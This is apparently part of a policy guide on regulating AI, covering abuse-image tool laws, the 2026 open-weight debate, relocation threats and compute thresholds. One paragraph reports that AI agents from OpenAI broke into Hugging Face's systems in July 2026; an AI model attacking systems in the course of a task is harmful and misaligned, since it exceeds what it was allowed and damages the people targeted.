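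The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, targets the file itself. It contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to produce child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ordinary Stable Diffusion is not such a tool, but an add-on trained for that purpose is. The weights alone may not reveal the purpose, so prosecutors would depend on messages, file names and the images used in training. Police will mostly find these files when they search a suspect's computer for other reasons, so the offence is unlikely to lead them to many copies they would otherwise have missed. It lets them charge someone who has the tool but has deleted the images, and it gives download sites a strong reason to remove such files. In November 2025 the government also proposed letting authorised testers check whether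 models can produce this material, which developers had been afraid to do because making the images is a crime even in a test. Such tests help before release, when the developer can still change the weights.

A European Union ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effects. The ban amends the AI Act, which regulates companies that sell AI systems or use them professionally and generally excludes private, personal use. Its likely targets are therefore "nudify" apps and websites, which serve customers who wouldn't know how to install a model. Someone who runs version 1.5 at home is generally subject to national criminal law instead.

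The image rules affected shops, payments and apps, and gave the police new charges to bring. No one has shown that they reduced the number of copies in private hands. Making the tools harder for casual users to find is worth doing when the harm accumulates case by case, as it does with fake nude pictures. Rules of this kind would come too late for a model that one person could use to cause a catastrophe.

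### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

The argument about whether to act before release became urgent in Washington in July 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Between those dates, newspapers reported that the Trump administration was considering trade block-lists, security warnings and possibly an executive order on open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that Chinese companies would be added to the Entity List, which requires American firms to get a licence before exporting to listed organisations. He added that Beijing was apparently considering export limits of its own.

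On 24 July the chip company Nvidia published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. It asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI and Google signed some days later. More than 230 organisations eventually signed, according to the software developer Dries Buytaert, whose post *Responsibility follows control* supports them. Most signatories have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models.

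Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. He supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In a Techdirt headline, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He compared open weights to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and argued that restrictions would guarantee that developers everywhere built on foreign models.

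The comparison with Linux works well against a ban on ordinary models, but Amodei was proposing a test for the most capable ones. Masnick's suspicion is better supported by how such a test would work. A closed developer can pass by surrounding its model with filters and banning users who misuse it. An open-weight developer cannot rely on either, and anyone can strip out its model's trained refusals, so it has to show that the model is safe without these protections. The same rule would therefore be much harder on open-weight developers. This is because their models are harder to control after release, but a low threshold would also give their closed competitors a large advantage. Much of the dispute is about where to set the threshold and who sets it.

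Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need capable models they can control. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so its staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI risk specialist, replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are credible, and they are a reason to give vetted defenders access to closed models with fewer refusals, though Hugging Face would then have depended on a supplier whose agents were attacking it.

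*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. That depends on whether the ban applies to publishing, hosting or running the models. The government could stop American developers from publishing them, subject to the First Amendment, but Chinese developers such as Moonshot would continue. It could forbid American hosts to offer Chinese models, which would make the largest ones harder and more expensive to use. It could forbid anyone to run them, and large companies would mostly obey, but people running models on laptops could ignore the ban at little risk.

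Businesses would feel the second and third of those bans most. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report which found that in August 2026 open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. American models could cost up to 30 times more per unit of text. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor programming tool, gave the congressional investigators written answers about which models they used. A rule could reach companies that answer such inquiries. An economic argument against a ban is that it would raise their costs, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns that it would also invite retaliation.

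By late 2026 the administration had not restricted Chinese models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration's voluntary security reviews would skip open-weight models. In November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule would not affect private copies, but it could embarrass an airline or a bank into switching models. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

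The leading American AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting it to those that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. It argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish theirs irregularly, which makes them hard to plan around.

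The proposal offers an incentive to a handful of companies instead of imposing a prohibition that many people could evade, and it has models evaluated before publication. Its weak point is the schedule, because a company that would lose its exemption by missing a promised release date would have a reason to hope that the evaluators found nothing. The institute concedes that the range of models that are both good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish is narrow. If no model met both conditions, the evaluators would need the authority to cancel a release without the company losing its exemption.

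## Step 5: Check whether developers can escape by moving

A rule that keeps a California company from publishing a dangerous model achieves little if the company can publish it from Nevada, or if a company in Beijing publishes an equally capable one. Opponents of AI bills often treat three separate predictions as one, though each needs its own evidence: the regulated companies will leave, the research will happen elsewhere, and foreign models will fill the gap even if nobody moves.

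| Prediction | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| The company will leave | Offices, staff or sales that moved because of the rule | A threat made while the bill was pending |
| The research will happen elsewhere | Laboratories or training runs that the rule no longer covers | A data centre in another state that the same company uses |
| Foreign models will fill the gap | A foreign model that is good enough for the harm in question and easy to get | A foreign model that is popular for ordinary work |

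### What the rule attaches to

Moving helps a developer only if the rule depends on where the developer is based. People can escape a tax on residents by moving away, but a rule on selling a product applies to every seller, wherever the seller is based. California, for example, bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Pork producers sued, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the US Supreme Court upheld the ban, refusing to strike down a state law merely because most of its practical effects fall in other states.

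California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies on a similar principle. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit registered in Delaware, so California law calls it a "foreign" corporation. In a memorandum with the company, the California Attorney General (2025) claimed authority over the nonprofit under a charity law that covers foreign nonprofits "doing business or holding assets in California". In a letter to leaders of Congress, the California Attorney General (2025) wrote that AI companies must obey the state's consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws "like anyone else doing business in our state".

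The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out that having headquarters in the US does not exempt a company from EU jurisdiction, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU.

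Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, its developer must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. An open licence can excuse a developer from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

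The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The upper limit on a fine is:

maximum fine = max(€15 million, 3% of worldwide annual turnover)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company that takes in €20 billion worldwide could owe €600 million, even if only €2 billion of its sales were in Europe. Moving its head office would change neither figure, so it could escape only by giving up its European customers. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns that the Act may also cover models kept in-house, which nobody outside the company can use directly. Under the Act's preamble, a model generally counts as being on the EU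 market once the developer has built it into a product sold there.

Collecting a fine is harder. As Goldsmith conceded about the internet, a state can rarely enforce its law against people abroad who have nothing on its territory, so a laboratory in Shenzhen with no European customers could probably ignore one. In late August the Commission asked companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, and by 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, according to Arab48. It did not name them. The requests do not mean that any company broke the law, and it is too early to know how the Commission would deal with one that refused to cooperate.

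### Threats to leave Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply but might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they meet the Act's requirements. After the Commission's new powers took effect, OpenAI and Google said they would keep cooperating with it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that Europe wanted the newest models but would not lower its safety standards to get them, according to *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, an article in the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist.

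Companies have withheld products from a market more often than they have left it. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its next Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported a study by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, which found that developers delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The study attributes this to data protection rules, most of which are older than the AI Act.

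That is a real loss for Europeans who wanted those models. But about nine in ten releases were neither delayed nor blocked, and a company that holds back a product to avoid breaking a rule has not escaped the rule. If the rule is meant to keep untested models off the market, a delay may be what lawmakers wanted.

The bigger test may come when the Commission first orders a company to change or withdraw a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until somebody proves it complies could hurt more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

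### Threats to leave California

In August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (MPR News (2024)). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, was among the critics who argued that it would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can check those predictions.

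On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires the largest developers to be open about safety. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply (California Governor's Office, 2025). According to StateScoop, a news site on technology in state government, critics had warned that the law could push AI development out of California, which has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies.

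A year later there was no sign of an exodus:

- Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet of offices in San Francisco in the first months of 2026, a pace that would rival the city's 1996 peak. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) attributes the surge largely to AI start-ups.
- In July, AI companies accounted for 46% of demand for technology offices in the United States, and a single San Francisco district for a quarter of that, as Dina (2026), in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*, reported.
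- By November, AI companies had signed more than half of the city's office leasing for the year. One tenant was OpenAI's hardware business, which took 115,000 square feet (World Journal's *OpenAI神祕團隊 租下金山萬坪辦公室*).

New York has become the AI industry's largest office market outside San Francisco, but companies are opening offices there to be near customers and investors, according to The Business Times' *AI companies race for space in New York*.

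Leases are crude evidence because they don't show how many more companies would have come without SB 53, and a boom this large could hide a few departures. Companies that stayed under SB 53, a disclosure law, might still have left under SB 1047, which would have exposed them to more liability.

OpenAI also promised to stay, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Attorney General Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured a commitment that the company "will remain right here in California". The memorandum is weaker, because it keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state only as far as its directors' legal duties allow. It also requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the parent agrees to move the headquarters. The promise is also poor evidence of what OpenAI thought of SB 53, since the company needed Bonta not to oppose its restructuring.

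Some people did leave California, but over a tax. *Missing Link*, on the German technology site heise online, reports that discussion of a proposed wealth tax led Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, to move several of their companies to Nevada and Florida. The investor Peter Thiel moved his firm Thiel Capital to Miami. Moving can help someone avoid a tax of that kind because the tax depends on where a person lives. But moving from San Francisco to Miami would not free an AI company from a rule on what it sells to Californians.

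A threat to move can also succeed without anybody moving. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for minors. Technology companies had warned that it would encourage them to relocate their headquarters and invest elsewhere, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. Wong (2025), in *State Yields on AI Laws*, a Los Angeles Times report, described the companies as telling politicians to back down or they would leave. Newsom's veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025), argued instead that banning the tools would not prepare young people for a world full of AI. Both motives may have played a part. The threat was about jobs and tax revenue, so legislators should treat it as a possible cost of the bill, not as evidence that the bill would have been unenforceable.

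### Doing the research elsewhere

A company can move its research without moving its headquarters. OpenAI, for instance, uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, where land and power are easier to find than in San Francisco. It still has the same customers and answers to the same attorney general. Moving the research avoids a rule only if the people doing it also give up the regulated market or hide their connection to the research.

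Guido Appenzeller, an investor at a16z, argues for this prediction in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an a16z conversation with his colleague Matt Perault. He says chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years, so any fixed compute threshold will eventually cover hobbyists, who will ignore the law or do the work abroad. That is a good reason to let regulators update the threshold. But he also says that a start-up could choose not to offer its model in a strict state, then adds that "maybe the state will pursue me wherever I am". If so, moving would not free a start-up from the risk of enforcement.

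### Foreign models

The prediction about foreign models is the hardest of the three to answer, because it doesn't require anyone to move. Appenzeller points to capable Chinese models that people everywhere already download, and argues that blocking American ones would mainly burden developers who obey the law: "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules." In August 2026, the national security law site Just Security published a similar argument that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China's.

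How far he is right depends on the comparison between two models. Let *D* be the ability, at some dangerous task, of the best model that the rule would keep from criminals, and *F* the ability of the best foreign model that they can get anyway. The rule reduces the ability available to them by:

max(D, F) − F

If the foreign model is at least as good, the result is zero. A ban on American open-weight models that Chinese ones already match would therefore do nothing about misuse, and American developers would lose their customers. But the best closed American models still lead by some months on cyber tasks, so a duty to guard their weights or check who uses them keeps some capabilities from criminals during that time. Other rules don't depend on *F*. A duty to report safety incidents, for example, gives the government information about American companies regardless of what Chinese companies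 publish.

### What China regulates at home

China has had rules on generative AI since August 2023, although people who make this argument sometimes describe Chinese developers as unregulated. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China must train on lawfully obtained data and keep forbidden political content out of the answers. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment. The authorities can block foreign services that break the rules, so China also regulates access to its market. But the rules exempt models that developers do not offer to the Chinese public, and they have not stopped companies from publishing model weights for the rest of the world.

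Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, gives the best account of this gap. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he reasons that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so its officials must have judged the risks of recent releases acceptable. The releases put Chinese technology into workflows abroad and attract investors to start-ups. They also suit companies that don't have enough chips to serve many users themselves.

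Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because China already identifies and monitors its internet users. He thinks a serious cyber threat to China might change it, as might proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, though Beijing could respond to such proof by requiring safer training. He also suggests that officials may feel able to wait, because Chinese models trail American ones and the Americans will probably run into any new danger first.

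The top leadership has not settled the question either. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source, but he also called for security and controllability. Webster reads this as a tension that Beijing has yet to resolve.

### Predicting what a rival will do

A rival country that leaves developers free now may restrict them later. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Reuters revealed nine days before Xi's speech that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. Beijing has since published draft export controls. The Jamestown Foundation, which follows Chinese policy, thinks "tiered governance" for open-weight models may be coming.

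Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, but returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, so the earlier decision did not prove that China was closing its models. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, people within the same laboratory can be divided over whether to publish weights. If Beijing did stop new releases, the models already published would stay in circulation, so *F* would stop rising but would not fall.

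The opposite mistake is to assume that a rival will copy one's own rules. Supporters of EU regulation often cite the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt European standards worldwide because that is easier than running two systems. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found clear traces of Europe's data protection law in AI companies' privacy policies around the world, but only Mistral, a European company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. The study borrows the phrase "Brussels Mirage" from a legal commentary and describes few other governments imitating the Act. Companies may still adopt the Act's standards worldwide, since the study's evidence dates from before the Commission could impose fines, and privacy policies are an odd place to look for compliance with safety rules. Governments such as China's have less reason to follow,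 because they lose no customers by ignoring EU rules.

Webster warns against both kinds of forecast. One of his professors once observed that American scholars kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer, which was more a question about their own theory than about China. Webster suspects that asking why Beijing has not yet banned open weights may be similar.

A legislator can avoid relying on either forecast by asking what the rule would achieve if foreign developers kept publishing at their present pace. Incident reports would still be useful, and so would a few months' head start for defenders if they used it. A ban on American models as capable as the best Chinese ones would not be worthwhile under that assumption, even if some U.S. officials expected China to adopt a similar ban.

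## Step 6: Measure how far the rule can rest on computing power

A developer that moves to another state still needs thousands of chips, so many proposals for AI rules start from computing power. Export rules let a government influence who trains large models by controlling the supply of chips, but they fail when people get chips elsewhere. Compute thresholds place a duty on any model whose training took more than, say, 10^26 operations. They stop working when the number of operations no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

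### Why chips are easier to control than files

The usual case for relying on compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Several of the nineteen researchers who wrote it were then at OpenAI. The paper argues, for four reasons, that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that building a model also requires.

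Large-scale compute is detectable because the data centres that house it need building permits, cooling and a lot of electricity. Only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023.

Computing power is also excludable, because the owner of a chip can stop others from using it. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same moment, whereas a million people can read the same research paper. Computing power is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. Finally, a few companies control the supply.

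Sastry and colleagues rated each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

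The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement. They also concede that a government could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and that finding a data centre doesn't show what is running in it.

"Quantifiable" is the most doubtful of the four when a rule uses compute as a measure. Counting the operations that went into a particular model requires the developer's records, whereas anyone with access to a building can count the chips in it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order both relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Outside estimates are too rough to replace those reports. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based partly on the company's remarks about cost, ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. An inspector with that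 estimate could not tell whether the model was far below a 10^26 threshold or right at it.

### Who makes and owns the chips

A chokepoint is a stage that many actors must pass through and few control. The production of AI chips has several in a row.

| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020 |
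| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all |
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Over 60% of AI computing power in early 2026 |
| Ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025 |

ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without them, but much less efficiently. The manufacturing figure, which Sastry and colleagues cite, covers chips at 10 nanometres and below. Samsung made the other 10% of those chips.

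Nvidia's share is harder to compare over time. Sastry and colleagues put it above 90% in 2023, counting only graphics processors for data centres. The newer figure, from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, also includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. An order to Nvidia alone would miss a large and growing part of the supply.

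A government's ability to use these chokepoints depends on where it is. The Dutch government can tell ASML what to sell, and the United States has influence over several of these companies, but California's legislature has none over TSMC. California can regulate developers and cloud companies that do business in the state, and ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024, and their share rose to 71% within two years.

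Four of the five also develop their own AI models. If cloud companies had to report customers who train large models, Google would report on its competitors while its own training went unreported. A reporting duty for cloud companies therefore needs a matching duty for companies that train on their own chips.

### What 10^26 operations take

Chip speed, utilisation (the share of that speed a training run achieves) and rent determine how hard it is to cross a threshold. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a run might achieve 40% of that speed:

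10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

With 10,000 chips the run takes about 290 days, and at $2 an hour for each chip it costs about $140 million.

The speed is somewhat out of date because many developers now train on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 8-bit training at 30% of peak speed. On those assumptions, the run takes 46 million chip-hours, or 193 days on 10,000 chips.

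The rent figure is now too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40% as demand for AI services jumped, and Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* puts the new price at $2.35 an hour. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), written for a company that rents out chips, found rates from $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median of $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud business charges $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve in blocks and pay for in advance.

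| Hourly rent | 69 million chip-hours | 46 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | $93 million |
| $2.35 | $163 million | $109 million |
| $3.39 | $235 million | $157 million |
| $5.97 | $415 million | $276 million |

A customer who rents 10,000 chips for most of a year can probably negotiate a lower price, so the upper rows are more realistic. Every row leaves out staff, data, failed runs and the experiments before the final run.

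These sums are small for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so $163 million is about a day and a half of its spending. Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta can perform an effective 3 × 10^20 operations a second, enough to finish a 10^26 run in four days. Crossing the threshold is therefore no longer rare. The first model above it was probably xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

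### Who could do it unnoticed

Satellites might not find the 10,000-chip run. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s and drew 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is about 1.1 kilowatts a chip, so 10,000 chips would need around 11 megawatts, about as much as 9,000 American homes use. The data centres that Sastry and colleagues had in mind draw more than 100 megawatts. The 10,000 chips would also be a tiny part of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May.

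But few people could do the run in secret. A start-up would have to raise more than $100 million and pay it to a cloud company, which would know how many chips the start-up was renting and for how long. A criminal gang would face the same problem and probably more scrutiny. Large developers that own their chips could hide the run much more easily. OpenAI, for example, could finish it in less than two days using its whole fleet. Governments could also hide one.

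A poorly drawn rule can leave gaps even for renters. Besides its threshold for models, Biden's order required reports on clusters of chips that had very fast connections and could exceed 10^20 operations a second, which takes 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The 10,000-chip cluster is a tenth of that size. A developer with 90,000 chips would also have fallen below the cluster threshold, and could have trained a 10^26-operation model in about a month. Officials would have learned of it only if the developer had reported the model itself.

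### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, for example by improving the network's design or choosing better data. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a task that needs F₀ operations today will need, after *t* years:

F = F₀ / g^t

The table starts from 10^26 operations and assumes today's chips throughout, rented at $2.35 an hour. Faster or cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

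| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after three years | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8.7 million | $20 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.6 million | $6 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 320,000 | $760,000 |

At the slowest of these rates, the task remains out of reach for most organisations, while at the fastest a small company could afford it. Nobody knows *g* very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. A widely quoted 2024 study put it at 2.83.

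The most detailed recent estimate is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*. It assumes that a model's score depends on its training compute, *F*, and on the quality of its training recipe, *b*:

C = k · ln F + b

The number *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys. To find it, the researchers looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A higher *b* allows a developer to reach the same score with less compute, by a factor of:

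e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The estimate of *k* rests on twelve models, and small differences in it matter a lot because the projected cost is divided by *k* again each year. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, though the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. At 50 times a year, a run that costs $163 million today would cost about $1,300 in three years, which is a good reason not to project the top of the range very far.

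Researchers also dispute where the savings come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to developers switching from an older kind of network to the transformer, which all leading language models now use, and training smaller models on more text for the same budget. Both changes help more as the budget grows, so much of the apparently steady progress may be a result of companies spending more. If so, somebody with 500 chips would not get the full sixfold saving each year. This is encouraging for thresholds, but it depends on extrapolating from experiments.

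### Is compute a measure of danger?

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research laboratory Cohere For AI when she wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that fixed thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and because small recent models often beat much larger old ones. She recommended that governments adjust any threshold as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

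The Rosetta Stone figures give a rough idea of how much a compute count misses. The capability of leading models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, while their training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Extra compute therefore accounts for 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units, which is about half of the improvement. The other half comes from better recipes, which a count of operations does not measure. The true split could be quite different because *k* is uncertain.

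Biology is a harder case because models trained on genetic sequences can be useful for dangerous work with a small fraction of a chatbot's compute. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them. A training run of that size takes 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $163,000. Sastry and colleagues list specialised models with low compute needs among the limits of their approach. A threshold can still establish that a duty applies to a laboratory, but compute isn't a chokepoint at that price.

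Defenders of thresholds answer that new dangers should appear first in the models with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes beat large ones, but points out that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most compute. Later evidence on cyber skills mostly fits this, since the strongest closed models have stayed ahead of the open-weight ones. But the argument covers only the first model with a given ability, not a cheaper model that acquires the same ability two years later.

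*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds more modestly, as one tool among many. Regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine, then base their decisions on tests of what those models can do. This answers Hooker's objection only if crossing the threshold has mild consequences. Testing a harmless large model takes some of its developer's staff time. A ban would block every harmless model above the threshold, a serious loss that would make Hooker's criticism decisive.

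The paper also suggests counting "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in efficiency. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a run of 4 × 10^24 operations three years from now would count as about 10^26 of today's operations. The idea is sensible, but legislators would have to write a value for *g* into law, and a developer could challenge it in court by citing the Rosetta Stone range of 1 to 50.

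Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* raises a different problem, that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. That is true, but companies that spend billions on chips already have a strong reason to, and a duty to file a report is unlikely to change how anybody trains a model. The incentive would be stronger if crossing the threshold brought heavy liability, especially for a start-up that could redesign its training run to stay just below it.

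### Smaller models and longer answers

A developer can also get round a threshold by distilling a large model into a small one, which may perform nearly as well with far fewer training operations. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this might not work under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations but also lets regulators classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. Legislators could also add the large model's compute to the small one's total. This is straightforward if one company trained both, but a developer that distilled somebody else's model by querying it won't know how much compute went into that model.

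Gains at inference are harder to count. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes many attempts, can do better than the same model answering at once. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time and the user can check whether an answer works. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Nobody has trained anything, so the model's training total is unchanged. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference. The paper still describes training thresholds as useful for identifying models that deserve attention early on.

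Companies have also been putting more of their compute into inference. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI estimates that a single training run of 10^27 operations would have tied up at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI then had. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. A company in that position may improve its products substantially without a record-breaking training run.

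But long answers take computing power, and thousands of AI agents working for days will show up in a cloud company's billing records even if the model they run is small. A regulator could therefore require cloud companies to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power, whatever they use it for. Such a rule would miss a single user who needs only a few attempts.

### Training in many places at once

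A rule that depends on finding large data centres would fail if developers could train large models without them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that policy debates often confuse two ways of doing this. In distributed training, a developer splits one run across several clusters. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small companies contribute their own machines over the internet.

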